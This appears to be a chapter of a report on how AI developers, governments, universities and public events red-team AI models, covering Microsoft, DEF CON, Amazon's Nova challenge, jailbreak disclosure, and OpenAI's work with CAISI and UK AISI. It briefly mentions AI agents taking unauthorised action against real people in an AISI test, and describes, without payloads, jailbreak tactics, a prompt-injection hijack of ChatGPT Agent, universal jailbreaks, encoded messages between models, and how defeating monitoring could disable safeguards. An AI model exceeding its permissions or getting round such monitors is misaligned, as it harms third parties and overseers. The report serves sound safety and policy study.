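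Employees can also test a product's layers separately. While building the image generator MAI-Image-1, Microsoft's developers first attacked the model with every filter off and found that it could produce some harmful pictures. They then switched on the filters for prompts and images, looked at what still got through and added detectors to catch it. A final review found that the model sometimes added children to scenes when nobody had asked for them, so the developers made the filter stricter, accepting that it would block some innocent pictures. A tester with only the finished product can see a refusal but cannot tell which layer caused it or what would happen if that layer failed.

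Employees who know a system well can still miss serious flaws in it. External researchers discovered that an attacker could use Microsoft's Copilot assistant to open files without leaving the usual entry in the audit log, which companies rely on to see who has read what. Microsoft's staff then searched more than 90 million entries in a separate set of security logs and found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. Only people inside the company could repair the flaw and check whether it had harmed customers.

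The supply of skilled testers limits all of this work. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, say that testers spend weeks assembling their attacks and scoring tools by hand. All three work for Dreadnode, which offers software to shorten the job, so they have an interest in making it sound slow, but Dheekonda has first-hand experience as one of the 17 Phi-3 testers.

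### Pressure from managers and deadlines

Microsoft's own publications are unlikely to describe testers being pressured to go easy on a product. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or did closely related work, recruiting them through social media and personal contacts. Eight were on the staff of technology companies, two worked for outside testing firms, five were university researchers and two worked on government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience. The interviews show how testing can go wrong inside an organisation, but not how often it does or whether it has happened at Microsoft.

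Testing often started too late. Eleven interviewees said it began only once the software was built, and four said it began just before release. Fixing a serious problem at that stage is expensive and delays the product. One employee, who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up virtually, said the team came under great pressure when early results fell below the standard for Apple's App Store, and her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides.

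Two of the accounts came from testers at outside firms. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that they should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another had helped attack a weather-forecasting system. His team fabricated disaster reports, which managers at first thought might be useful for publicity, and then gained enough access to pause the sensors that supplied the system's data. The defenders could not fix the flaw, and angry managers ordered the attacks to stop. Working for an outside firm had not protected these testers from pressure, because the people who commissioned the work could still end it.

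Ren and colleagues also found some support for the idea that insiders share their developers' blind spots. One interviewee, a university researcher judging internal teams from outside, said that testers who know how a model was trained look for the flaws its training suggests and become less creative. An expert working on a government project described a different mistake. A manager there told testers to avoid any attack already published online, on the assumption that the engineers would have fixed it. Microsoft's Phi-3 testers, by contrast, included well-known jailbreaks.

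Some organisations wanted little more than proof of compliance. One employee of a social media company checked whether its chatbot used words from a list of banned terms, and his team's discussions did not go beyond the list. An engineer at an online retailer said her company did not want to be the least compliant in its industry but would "aim to be the second least", because a safer product would be worse for customers.

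Testers often had little standing to object. On one project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and on another the entire red team was four part-time interns. Most companies offered no formal psychological support to people who spent their days reading or watching harmful material. One company gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom managers considered less likely to quit.

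Microsoft's arrangements avoid some of these problems. Testers joined the Phi-3 cycle before the developers had finished training, and the red team does not report to the product groups whose work it attacks. It also has its own automated tools, whereas 11 of the 15 red-teamers Ren and colleagues asked about such tools did not rely on those available, despite having high hopes for them. But the team still belongs to the company that sells the products and sets their release dates. Its separation from the product groups would help little if senior executives wanted a release to go ahead. Feffer and colleagues had identified this conflict of interest in internal testing generally.

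### Recruiting outsiders through the External Red Team Alliance

On 27 July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA, as an extension of its own team. Siva Kumar wrote that many of the most serious failures can be found only with specialist knowledge, or familiarity with a language or region, that "no single internal team can fully replicate". The Phi-3.5 tests were an early example, because the team had to find fluent speakers before it could test the model in three widely used languages. Those tests also suggest that new languages may not always reveal new failures. When the testers tried role-playing scenarios specific to Dutch and Chinese culture, the model produced harmful content, but it produced similar content when prompted in English. Less widely used languages may be different, but the team has published little about them.

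The alliance has two parts. In the first, Microsoft has given money to 18 university laboratories on six continents, with no conditions on how they use it. NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group, which studies the long-term risks of highly capable AI, received $25,000. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI* (Pistorius, 2026) gives the same figure for a laboratory at the University of Washington. If all 18 received that amount, the total was $450,000.

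Microsoft's gifts to the university laboratories have no conditions, so the laboratories can choose questions that would not help Microsoft's products, though a laboratory that hopes for a second gift has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The gifts also don't commit the laboratories to any particular test. Some of them study how attackers can manipulate AI systems, while others study how AI can help defend computer networks, which may never reveal a failure in a Microsoft model. University groups also face other limits, including limited access to unreleased models.

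The second part is closer to ordinary red-teaming. Microsoft is recruiting researchers, working security specialists and regional experts to join its operations where its own staff lack knowledge of, for example, a type of attack, a technical field, or a language and its culture. This could give outsiders the same early access and contact with engineers that employees have, but Microsoft would still decide what they test.

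Microsoft was already paying for outside help before it announced the alliance. Over the previous year it had worked with ten firms on general AI risk assessment and red-teaming, and with another eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also has formal agreements with the American and British government institutes that test AI. Siva Kumar now describes outside expertise, once a supplement, as essential in many cases. Microsoft says in its 2026 transparency report that it is still building the network of specialists.

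## University teams and public testing events

University teams and members of the public can often choose their own targets, unlike the specialists in Microsoft's alliance. However, they usually have to wait until a model is on sale, and its developer may not act on what they find. Two large attempts to organise such testers are a public challenge held at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023 and Amazon's competition for university teams.

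### The public challenge at DEF CON in 2023

Three groups organised the challenge: AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists; SeedAI, a non-profit that promotes responsible AI; and Humane Intelligence, which reviews AI products for their makers. Their Business Wire announcement, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, reports 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models, and Scale AI built the testing platform.

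Participants sat at one of 156 laptops and had 50 minutes to attempt as many of the 21 challenges as they could. The challenges appeared in random order. One was to make a model get a sum wrong, and another was to make it describe an invented sea or city as real. Others concerned political falsehoods and prejudice. Independent judges reviewed successful submissions and awarded points.

Each person held nearly eight conversations on average, or one every six or seven minutes if everyone had one full session. That is enough time to try a familiar trick on several challenges, but not to carry out a prolonged attack like those by Redwood's staff.

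Cody Ho, a computer science student at Stanford, won with 510 points. Ho told the organisers that learning how the attacks work was important, but the event was also "just really fun for me". The top three participants each received a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

The organisers made a particular effort to include people whom technology companies rarely consult. They brought in 220 community college students and others from such groups, from 18 states. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told ITPro Today that public events capture a wider range of perspectives than a typical professional red team. That is plausible, but the organisers' figures cover the number of people and conversations without breaking down the kinds of failure found. There are also no results from a professional team on the same 21 challenges, so readers cannot tell from these figures whether the crowd found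 anything different.

CyberScoop reported that the event had exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems, but the detailed results came much later. *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) covered the organisers' transparency report in early April 2024, nearly eight months after the event, and the organisers did not plan to publish the full data until August. By then OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released newer models.

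*DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* (Crouse, 2023) reports that the data went to the White House science office and a group of members of Congress interested in AI. It is much less clear what the developers did with the data. The organisers named the developers as partners in the transparency report, but announced no commitment to fix what participants had found.

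### A participant's account of the 2024 event

Participants in the second challenge, at DEF CON in August 2024, tested a single open model, OLMo. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, was ready to respond to their reports. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), a panel from OLMo's safety programme decided which reports justified changing the model's documentation and paid cash bounties for them.

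A researcher from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described taking part. He began by trying to jailbreak the model and got it to discuss a biological attack by switching between languages. The judges accepted this after asking for more statistical detail. On the second day the organisers introduced a higher tier of bounty that required hundreds of samples showing that a failure was common. They also required submissions in English, because the judges had struggled to grade answers in Japanese and Korean.

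After talking to an organiser, the researcher realised that his real target was the model card, which sets out what a model can do and how often it should fail. The card did not mention legal advice. He asked the model to summarise laws that did not exist, and it invented their contents. He wrote eight such prompts, measured how often each one worked and sent in a report. The judges asked for twenty, so he wrote twelve more and won the prize for the best single submission.

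The Allen Institute added a warning to the model card that OLMo might give professional advice by accident and should not replace a qualified professional. The response was quick and visible, but the bounty rewarded a change in the documentation, which does not stop a model from inventing laws. The researcher concluded that anyone testing a model's legal advice would need a panel of lawyers, though he had succeeded without one because it is easy to check whether a law exists.

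### Amazon's Nova AI Challenge

Amazon's competition gives university teams months rather than minutes to work. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes the first edition, in which five teams built programs to attack AI coding assistants and five built assistants to resist those attacks. Amazon gave the defenders an 8-billion-parameter model that it had made for the competition so that attackers could not study a public copy.

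In each tournament, every attacker faced every defender in 200 conversations, making 5,000 in all. Each conversation had up to five prompts and five replies. The attacker won if the assistant wrote Python code with a security weakness or helped with a cyberattack. An automatic scanner checked the code for weaknesses. If it found none, three cybersecurity experts read the conversation and decided by majority vote whether the assistant had helped with an attack.

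Amazon told the experts to focus on what the attacker had asked for, so that they didn't have to analyse every piece of code. If the request was malicious and the assistant replied with any code at all, the attacker won, even if the code was harmless. The results therefore measure how often assistants went along with malicious requests, which is not quite the same as how often they gave dangerous help.

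After the first tournament, attackers complained that they could not learn enough about each opponent from 200 conversations. Amazon added 200 unscored conversations per pairing before each later tournament. Teams could not adjust their programs by hand between this practice and the scored round, but the programs could adapt automatically.

### How repetition and over-refusal affected the scores

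Amazon wanted to stop attackers from repeating one successful trick, and defenders from refusing everything. It calculated the two scores as follows:

- Attack score = attack success rate per conversation × diversity ÷ 100
- Defence score = share of attacks resisted × (usefulness ÷ 100)⁴

Amazon measured diversity by comparing the wording of every pair of successful conversations, and lowered the score when they shared many words and phrases. In the third tournament, one team won 19% of its conversations against one defender but scored only 60 for diversity, which reduced its result to 11.4. Another team won 16% against the same defender but scored 93 for diversity, and finished ahead with 14.9.

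That was the lowest diversity score in any of the three tournaments, and most were above 90. The measure compared words, not methods, so a team could score well with the same trick throughout if it kept changing the wording. Sahai and colleagues saw some benefit in encouraging paraphrases because models can be sensitive to small changes. They chose a simple measure partly because they had no earlier tournament data to test a better one on.

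The usefulness score was the assistant's performance on harmless tasks as a percentage of the original model's, capped at 100%. The tasks included ordinary programming and questions about computer security. Amazon later applied the attackers' own simple jailbreak techniques to some harmless problems, to identify assistants that had learned to refuse anything phrased like an attack.

Because the formula raises usefulness to the fourth power, a 10% loss of usefulness cuts the defence score by about a third. In the first tournament, one assistant resisted 87.1% of attacks but had a usefulness of only 74.7, so its defence score was 27.1. It ranked below an assistant that resisted 50.3% of attacks but had lost no usefulness. By the third tournament, all five assistants had a usefulness above 95. This suggests the teams had learned to avoid over-refusal, at least on the kinds of task Amazon checked.

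### What the tournaments found

The table shows how many of the 5,000 conversations in each tournament the attackers won, and how they won. It leaves out a small number that defenders lost, apparently because of technical faults.

| Tournament | Insecure code | Help with a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| First | 967 | 587 |
| Second | 1,378 | 237 |
| Third | 1,039 | 178 |

Help with cyberattacks fell by more than two thirds. The second column may miss some cases, because the experts saw only conversations in which the scanner had found nothing. Attackers had also shifted their focus to insecure code. Sahai and colleagues think insecure code is harder to prevent because the assistant cannot simply refuse. It has to write a working program and detect any subtle weakness in it.

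They also say that the assistants became safer with each tournament, but the totals do not show a steady improvement. Attackers won about 31% of conversations in the first tournament, 32% in the second and 24% in the third. The attackers were also improving, and they had the practice round from the second tournament on, so the assistants may have improved more than these figures suggest.

Results depended heavily on which team was attacking. In the third tournament, the second-ranked assistant lost none of its conversations with one team, 1% with each of two others, 18% with a fourth and 65.5% with a fifth. A developer who had hired only one of the first three teams would have thought the assistant almost unbreakable.

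Rankings also changed a lot between tournaments. Defenders trained on the attacks that had beaten them, so a successful attacker's methods were likely to work less well next time. Sahai and colleagues worried that this gave teams a reason to save their best techniques for later, and suggested more frequent tournaments or a continuous competition. Gradual escalation from harmless requests, which Microsoft's testers had used on Phi-3, kept working.

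Four attacking teams and four defending teams reached the finals. Eight experts also attacked the assistants by hand there and judged the originality of the teams' attacks. Teams from Purdue University and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign won, and SiliconANGLE (2025) named teams from Czech Technical University and Nova University Lisbon as runners-up. Sahai and colleagues publish detailed scores for the three tournaments but not for the finals.

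### The second Nova challenge

In the 2026 edition, the assistants had to modify whole web applications, and the attackers looked for weaknesses in the results. Attacking teams also had to build a simulated ordinary user that asked the assistants for legitimate work. Sahai and colleagues had recommended a change of this kind because Amazon's staff could not write new tests of usefulness as quickly as the teams invented attacks. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* lists six tournament rounds from March to August, a final in September and an announcement of the winners in October.

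Under Amazon's rules, each of the ten universities receives $250,000, ten times what Microsoft gave individual laboratories. The money should support two full-time students and a month of a professor's salary, and the university may keep up to 35% for administration. Including $700,000 in prizes, Amazon's cash commitment is $3.2 million, excluding computing credits and its own staff costs.

Amazon's grants, unlike Microsoft's, have many conditions. Each team must publish a paper detailed enough for other researchers to repeat the work. The team needs Amazon's written approval to submit any further paper elsewhere, and must make the changes Amazon requests to protect confidential or sensitive information. Amazon owns everything that the models and attack programs produce during the competition. It also gets a permanent free licence to use the teams' inventions.

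In return, the students get access that universities rarely have. The University of Washington's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams* (2026), a copy of Amazon's announcement, says that teams can work with versions of Amazon's Nova models from different stages of training and add their own data during training.

### What limits academic testing

Outside such programmes, academics usually get access to a commercial model when the public does. By then criminals can exploit its weaknesses too, and the developer has less reason to delay or redesign it. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They found that members of the public at these events could likewise judge finished systems but had no part in shaping those still in development.

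Limited budgets restrict what academics can do, even with a released model. Professor Xiangyu Zhang of Purdue, whose university won the first attackers' prize, said that Amazon's support allowed experiments "that would be difficult on our academic budget". Suitable researchers are also scarce. A member of the Czech team told Czech Technical University that few research groups anywhere work on both cybersecurity and language models.

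Students also graduate and take their experience with them. Amazon's rules add to this loss by requiring anyone who leaves the university during the competition to immediately return or destroy all non-public materials. Academic publishing is also slow. Amazon held its first tournament in January 2025, and the paper describing it came out in August. A developer can fix a weakness before the paper comes out, but only if the researchers have a way to report it.

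The legal risk is harder to measure. Asking a model for harmful output generally breaks the developer's terms of use, whatever the purpose. The developer can then close the tester's account, which stops the research even without a lawsuit. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) that existing law protects people who test software security but needs to cover tests for problems such as bias and harmful output. He added that real examples of discouraged research would help the case for reform.

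### Safe harbours and shared reporting

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asked developers to promise not to sue researchers, or suspend their accounts, for testing models in good faith. Such a safe harbour would remove the threat of punishment, but it would not oblige developers to read researchers' reports or fix the problems they describe.

A second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), took up that problem. Its 34 authors include specialists in law, security and social science. They want protection for researchers and a shared system for reporting flaws, as Longpre and Appel (2025) explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Their plans include a standard report form and a central body to coordinate disclosure, according to an article by Myers for Stanford.

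Developers have adopted only parts of this. The table summarises the position in August 2026, as described in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

| Developer | How an outsider can report a jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Acceptance by OpenAI and a confidentiality agreement |
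| Anthropic | Similar bounty programme for the same weapons | Acceptance by Anthropic and a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic | Separate programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid; publication after agreeing the timing |
| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form | No guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | None stated |
| Meta | Excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme | Not applicable |

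None of these arrangements provides the general protection requested in the 2024 paper. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether companies' existing safe harbours cover jailbreaks, because the security programmes that offer those safe harbours often exclude jailbreaks. Google says it excludes them because such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this.

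Both men have a stake in this. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of dangerous request, including one about a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. They regard Anthropic's cyberattack programme as the best model for others, but note that it followed reports that the US government had suspended access to Fable 5 over a jailbreak.

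A jailbreak written for one company's model often works on another's, but a tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement with the first company may not be free to warn the second. Even without an agreement, the tester might have to fill in a dozen forms to report the jailbreak, which could take a day or more.

FLARE-AI, a free reporting website launched in July 2026, is meant to replace those forms with one. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) explains that users answer at least six questions and can add detail in up to 30 fields. The site then suggests which developers, security agencies and public databases should receive the report. If the problem involves sexual images of children, the site directs the user to the proper authorities and does not accept the material. The designers consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, and Anthropic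 and Google were among the developers that advised them.

FLARE-AI is still a demonstration site. Only a few organisations have agreed to receive reports directly, so most users must download their report and send it themselves. Carnegie Mellon University compares the site to the established system for reporting software weaknesses, in which an independent centre can coordinate repairs among several companies. FLARE-AI could work this way if developers join. The site cannot give users legal protection or release them from a confidentiality agreement.

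### What universities add

Academic teams normally publish their methods, so other people can check and reuse them. All ten teams in the first Nova challenge published papers on their attacks or defences. By contrast, the OpenAI and Anthropic bounty programmes bar testers from disclosing their findings without permission, and Anthropic's rule applies even after the company has fixed the weakness. Criminals can also use published attacks, but researchers can withhold the harmful details or wait until the weakness is fixed.

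Academics can also publish disappointing results. The Nova tables include an attacker that failed in all 200 attempts against one assistant, and Feffer and colleagues criticised red-teaming itself. A company that sells red-teaming would have little reason to pay for such criticism. But university researchers depend on sponsors too, and Amazon's right to approve further papers shows how a grant can reduce their freedom.

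A paying client directs testers towards its own products and the failures that would cost it most. Researchers with public money can study harms to people who are not important customers, or languages in which a product sells poorly. The DEF CON organisers tried to do something similar by inviting more than 60 Black and Brown residents of Greenwood, a historic district of Tulsa, and by asking participants to look for prejudice. But both the 2024 DEF CON event and the first Nova challenge ended up requiring attacks in English or computer code, because the organisers could not count on judges who understood anything else.

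## How OpenAI works with outside experts and government institutes

OpenAI has asked outsiders to attack its most important models since early 2022, starting with the image generator DALL-E 2. These testers often get access to a model before its public release, which university teams rarely do. Most work on terms set by OpenAI, which selects them, decides which version they see and usually requires confidentiality. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs such a project, called a campaign.

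Like Microsoft, OpenAI wants outside testers who know things its own staff don't. Ahmad and colleagues also say that independent testers reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest, but OpenAI's control over the terms of the testing limits this benefit.

### Choosing the questions and the testers

OpenAI's staff make the initial choice of what to test, because they have seen the early results and know what the model should be able to do. For each area, they try to write down who might be harmed, how, and who or what might cause the harm. For GPT-4, they prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they were more concerned with misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people. Outside experts can then narrow or widen the list of areas to test.

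OpenAI can use automated tests instead of human testers in areas where it has tests it trusts. Human testers help most when a model can do something new and nobody yet knows what a good test would measure.

OpenAI set up its Red Teaming Network to have suitable people on call. OpenAI (2023) invited applications from experts in 26 fields, including chemistry, child safety, law and linguistics, and did not require experience with AI. It promised to pay members for their time but did not publish a rate, and it warned that their work might stay confidential indefinitely. A member might contribute as little as five hours in a year. That could be enough for a lawyer to notice that a model invents court cases, but not for anyone to get to know a system as well as Microsoft's full-time testers can.

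### Four levels of access

The testers' results depend heavily on which version of the model they attack. Ahmad and colleagues describe four levels of access, summarised below.

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, without safeguards | What the model might do if nothing held it back, in time to influence its training | Hard to use, and unlike anything the public will get |
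| Unreleased, with some safeguards | Whether the model itself refuses dangerous requests | Lacks many of the protections around the final product |
| Unreleased, with safeguards in the model and around it | Whether filters and other outer protections work | May still lack account bans and other enforcement |
| Released product | How the whole system stands up to attack | Users may meet a flaw before testers do |

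Early access gives OpenAI the most time to act on findings, but early findings are also the most likely to be out of date by release. A tester might spend a week on a weakness that the next round of training would have removed anyway.

A model without safeguards can also seem less capable than it is. Developers teach a model to refuse in the same late stage of training that gives it much of its usefulness, so a version from before that stage may handle instructions badly. For recent models, OpenAI has avoided this problem by giving some testers a version that has finished most of its training but refuses less. Before the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used both this version and one close to the final model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), its safety report for the model, CAISI's cybersecurity specialists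 switched to the less restricted version when the other refused.

### Instructions, interfaces and records

OpenAI tells testers what the model can do, what safeguards it has and which risks matter most. When it wants to discover new risks, it gives testers open-ended instructions. When it already knows which risks concern it, it can specify the type of attacker, the subject and the format for reporting results.

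The way testers reach the model also affects what they find. Through a programming interface, they can send thousands of prompts automatically. In the ordinary product, they see what a user would experience. OpenAI has also built feedback pages where testers see several replies side by side and answer set questions about them. These pages produce structured data but steer testers towards particular tasks, whereas an ordinary chat window encourages exploration.

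For each finding, the tester normally records the prompt and the reply, or the whole conversation, along with the type of problem, a risk rating and the reasons for it. Ahmad and colleagues expect this format to become inadequate as models carry out longer tasks with more tools, because a single prompt and reply will no longer show what went wrong.

### Turning findings into repeatable tests

After a red-teaming campaign, OpenAI's staff have to decide whether each example the testers reported breaks an existing rule. If no rule covers it, they can write one or change how they want the model to behave. They may disagree with the tester, and the company has the final say.

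Testers found that the voice version of GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's own voice. Criminals could use this for fraud, but it was also a fault in the product even if no one was harmed. OpenAI used the testers' recordings to develop safeguards and a test that detects when the model departs from its assigned voice. Because the recordings included many accents, the company also used them to check whether the model performed equally well for different speakers.

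For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to expand a small number of human attacks into a large automated test. The testers had found weaknesses involving misleading pictures, images of self-harm and jailbreaks that produced sexual images, and GPT-4 wrote many more prompts like theirs. In DALL-E 3, a language model rewrites each user's request before the image generator receives it, so OpenAI also used GPT-4 to check whether that model had refused each bad request or changed it enough to make it acceptable.

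Some findings lead to new research. Testers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. OpenAI then studied whether one model could disguise or compress a message so that another could recover it.

OpenAI still builds tests from red-teaming. Before it released GPT-5.4, it replaced its old jailbreak benchmark with a harder one based on exercises in which the attacker adapts over several turns. Such tests are easy to repeat but, like any list of known attacks, they are better at catching old weaknesses than new ones.

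### Limitations that OpenAI acknowledges

Ahmad and colleagues call external red-teaming expensive and slow, and doubt that organisations with fewer resources could do it at scale. This is partly why they want to reuse the results in automated tests. They also warn that results can go out of date because developers keep changing a model after release.

Red-teaming can harm testers, who have to think like attackers and read disturbing material. Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support. Testers may also learn a dangerous technique that could leak, and seeing a model early may give them an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

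Red-teaming also gets harder as models improve, because testers need more expertise to judge whether an advanced answer is dangerous and must work harder to get a dangerous answer. Anthropic's crowdworkers already had trouble judging answers for lack of expertise in 2022. OpenAI's later biological tests relied on people with doctorates.

Models that can take actions pose a new risk that is not on the 2024 list. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its routine cybersecurity tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

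Ahmad and colleagues conclude that red-teaming needs risk thresholds set by someone outside the company and a way to hold developers accountable for what testers find. A campaign run by OpenAI does not provide either of these.

### Testing ChatGPT Agent for biological misuse

ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, could browse the web and operate a computer for a user. OpenAI had no definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as though it might. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. It also used one program to identify conversations about biology and a second, slower one to check whether each reply was safe to show.

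In its system card for the product, OpenAI describes a campaign by 16 members of the Red Teaming Network, all with relevant doctorates and experience of earlier biological tests. They attacked an unreleased version of the product that had early versions of the outer safeguards. Each tester chose from a set of marking schemes based on dangerous tasks and tried to score as high as possible.

The testers sent in 179 reports. They considered 110 unsafe and the other 69 safe but worth a second look, including 25 cases of over-refusal. Only 16 of the 179 exceeded OpenAI's threshold for biological risk. Before release, the company either fixed the problem behind each of the 16 or decided that its rules allowed the content. It does not say how many it fixed and how many it allowed, so the number of real failures could be well below 16. The gap between 110 and 16 also shows how much the count depends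 on whether the tester or the developer sets the standard.

OpenAI then used prompts from expert testers to evaluate the model without its outer safeguards. The near-final version answered 87.9% of them safely, compared with 96.9% of difficult prompts resembling those of ordinary users. It therefore failed about four times as often on the experts' prompts.

FAR.AI, the non-profit run by Adam Gleave, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT Agent. It found three weaknesses that would let an attacker past some, but not all, of the defences. It judged the product more resistant than comparable models it had tested, but warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools. If an attacker defeated that monitoring, much of the protection could fail at once.

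OpenAI also hired people with scientific training outside biology to act as novices. They answered questions about producing two dangerous biological substances, once with ChatGPT Agent and once with only search engines and similar resources. For one substance, average scores were 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. For the other, they were 36.9% with it and 37.8% without. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large benefit and found none, but the study could have missed a smaller one.

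OpenAI also used the campaign to test its own staff. For two days, it ran the testers' conversations through the system for detecting malicious users. The system flagged every tester who was active, and human reviewers banned their accounts.

### CAISI's attack on the agent

CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, tested whether an outsider could take over ChatGPT Agent while someone else was using it. OpenAI gave the CAISI team early access to learn how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released product.

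OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The CAISI team at first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then found that it could bypass those protections by combining the flaws with a prompt injection. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have remotely controlled the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on any website where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, presumably per attempt. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

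The attack required knowledge of both ordinary software security and language models. A tester who knew only software security might have reported two harmless bugs, and one who knew only language models might not have found them.

OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. This was possible partly because developers can often repair ordinary software without retraining a model. OpenAI does not say whether CAISI tested the repaired product against the original attack or variations of it.

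### Attack and repair with the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute's work on biological safeguards began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on a wide range of forbidden requests. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous than an isolated failure because an attacker can use it at every step of a long project.

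OpenAI gave the institute far more than a copy of the model. Its testers could use:

- early versions of the safeguards that the public never saw
- versions of the model with some of its restrictions removed
- OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the program that judged whether replies were safe

OpenAI also switched off some protections so that the institute could attack others separately, and stopped its system from banning the testers' accounts. The four levels in the 2024 paper describe versions of a model or product, whereas the institute also received information about how the safeguards reached their decisions. A tester who can read why a monitor blocked one attempt has a much better idea of what to change in the next.

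The two teams met about once a week. The institute attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful material in or out unchecked, which OpenAI fixed with engineering changes. In response to others, it changed how it enforced its rules or further trained its monitoring programs.

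The early work used OpenAI's o3 model and an older set of safeguards. Over four rounds, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. In the July system card, OpenAI said it had fixed all seven and would share the updated system for more testing. The institute had not yet tested that update when the card was published.

OpenAI says that by the end, the institute considered the full system substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal attacks, but they needed sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while developing them, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. This depends on the bans working, even against someone who spreads the attempts across several accounts, a tactic OpenAI lists among the threats it prepares for.

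Most of these details come from OpenAI. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had in-depth access, including private tools and details of the safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI took part. Both refer readers to the companies' accounts for the findings. OpenAI had good reason to present the work as a success, although it also disclosed flaws it could have withheld.

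### The unverified fix in GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. The UK institute had found that the model performed better on difficult cybersecurity tasks than any other it had tested, though its lead was within the margin of error. In one of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI made the model widely available but relied on safeguards to keep its most dangerous cyber abilities from ordinary users. It offered fuller access to security professionals whose identities it had verified.

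The institute also tested those safeguards and, in six hours, developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards and sent the institute a version to check, but because of what OpenAI calls "a configuration issue", the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

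OpenAI had hired other outside experts to attack the cybersecurity safeguards, and it says the final version blocked every serious jailbreak it had confirmed from their campaigns. An internal advisory group concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI could also investigate and suspend suspicious accounts.

The outside campaigns are weaker evidence than a new test by the institute would have been, because OpenAI had already used their findings to improve the safeguards, as Microsoft had with Phi-3. OpenAI also does not say whether the attacks it retried on the final version included the institute's jailbreak, what the configuration problem was, or why it did not wait for the institute to try again.

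Shakeel Hashim was more critical in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. He accepted that the model might be safe and that OpenAI's monitoring provided some extra protection, but objected that nobody outside the company could confirm it: "All we have to rely on is OpenAI's word." He argued that a private company should not make the final decision about releasing such a model, and that the same problem would arise with Anthropic or any other leading developer.

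The public record supports Hashim's narrower point, but whether governments should have the power to stop a release is a separate question. Giving an institute that power would make its mistakes and delays more serious and require it to decide how much resistance is enough, but without some such power, even very skilled testers can only advise.

In 2025, by contrast, the institute had months to attack successive sets of safeguards, so the people most likely to defeat OpenAI's repairs were able to test them.

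### Why a test of a snapshot may not hold for the product

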